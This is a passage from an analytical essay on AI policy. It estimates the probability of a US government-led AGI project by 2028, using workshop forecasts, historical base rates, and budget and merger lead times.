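*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* sets two conditions for a government-led project. The government must decide whether and when development of the model starts and stops, and it must acquire the finished model and decide how to use it. Officials don't have to manage the training from day to day. A president who can stop a company's training run but never receives the model doesn't meet the definition, and neither does a government that only gets a copy of whatever a company has built. According to the paper, a government with both powers could meet it.

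The definition therefore helps test the argument about first steps. The government can already ask for early access to a model, and the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend development in an emergency. If officials also gained the right to keep a copy and use it as they liked, and decided for themselves when training should begin, the private labs would be running a government project by this definition, even without Congress appropriating trillions of dollars. Early access for testing still gives officials far less than the right to keep a model and use it freely.

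The participants divided their 34% among five routes: 14% for a consortium of several labs, 9% for a single contractor, 4% for a government laboratory, 4% for nationalization partway through development and 3% for legal compulsion. Nationalization and compulsion together account for about a fifth of the total, so participants considered an official seizure of a company one of the less likely routes. They expected the public and lobbyists to resist nationalization, and one warned that employees might resign in protest.

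The eleven participants had also seen a set of 35 past American innovations. The government had led 78% of the very expensive projects in it and 57% of the technologies with both civilian and military uses, but only 23% of the major advances in AI. Weighting the five categories equally produced an estimate of 59%. Eight participants raised their forecasts partly because of these figures, but still ended far below 59%. The history of AI is probably the best guide of the five because it reflects today's companies and habits, although past models were not decisive weapons.

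The 34% cannot simply replace the 40% in the calculation. It assumes that AIR-10 arrives by 2035, and four participants thought a government project was less likely if AIR-10 arrived within a few years, because Washington would be too slow. That makes 34% too high for an arrival by 2028. But a project that began in 2028 and then lost to a private lab would confirm Aschenbrenner's forecast of one by 2028, while the workshop would count it as a failure. Discussion did little to reduce the participants' disagreement. Their first answers closely predicted their last ones, which suggests that they disagreed more about how governments behave than about facts they could have shared.

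### How much time is left

Aschenbrenner's project needs money and cooperation between rival labs, and both take time to arrange. The ordinary federal budget process is already almost too slow. The president is supposed to send Congress his request for the fiscal year that begins in October 2027 in February 2027. The next fiscal year starts only three months before the end of 2028. Congress has also passed all its regular spending bills on time in only four years since the present calendar began in 1976. When it is late, it usually passes stopgap bills, which normally prohibit new programs.

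A request for trillions would therefore have to enter the budget in 2027 for the money to be reasonably sure of arriving in time. The CHIPS Act suggests a similar date. Congress authorized subsidies for chip factories in January 2021 but did not fund them until August 2022, nineteen months later. At that pace, Congress would have to authorize an AGI project by the end of May 2027 for the money to arrive before 2029.

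Emergency money can come much faster. Trump signed a $2.2 trillion relief package on March 27, 2020, two weeks after declaring a national emergency over Covid. A shock in the autumn of 2028 could in principle produce an appropriation by December. But much of the Covid money went to people and businesses that could spend it at once, whereas a new computing cluster needs chips, power plants and buildings. Even if Congress funded the project in two weeks, it might have little computing capacity by the end of the year unless the government took over private companies' existing clusters.

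A full merger of the labs would probably need to start in 2027. Nippon Steel took eighteen months to complete its purchase of U.S. Steel, and a deal that slow would have to be announced by the end of June 2027 to close by the end of 2028. That sale was unusually contentious because the buyer was foreign, and the government could approve a merger it wanted much sooner. But boards and shareholders would still have to agree on what each lab was worth, and Google would have to decide how to separate DeepMind from the rest of its business, so six months would be quick even if everyone were willing.

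A consortium could start later because the labs would keep their owners. Under the Defense Production Act, companies that make a voluntary agreement with the government get some protection from antitrust suits. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency completed the text of such an agreement, on medical supplies, about three months after its first public meeting on it. At that pace, work on a similar agreement between the labs could begin as late as September 2028 and still meet the deadline. One participant in the workshop run by Anderson-Samways and Delaney argued that a consortium might need coordination more than government money, which would avoid the wait for Congress. Two others doubted that the rival labs could work together effectively. OpenAI has promised in its charter to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI, though the company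 would decide whether a government project qualified.

These lead times also show when the absence of a project will start to matter. Suppose that a project starting by the end of 2028 would have a 50% chance of starting by the end of 2027 and a 90% chance of starting by September 2028. If none has appeared, and there is no other evidence, the original 40% probability falls to 25% at the end of 2027 and to about 6% by September 2028.
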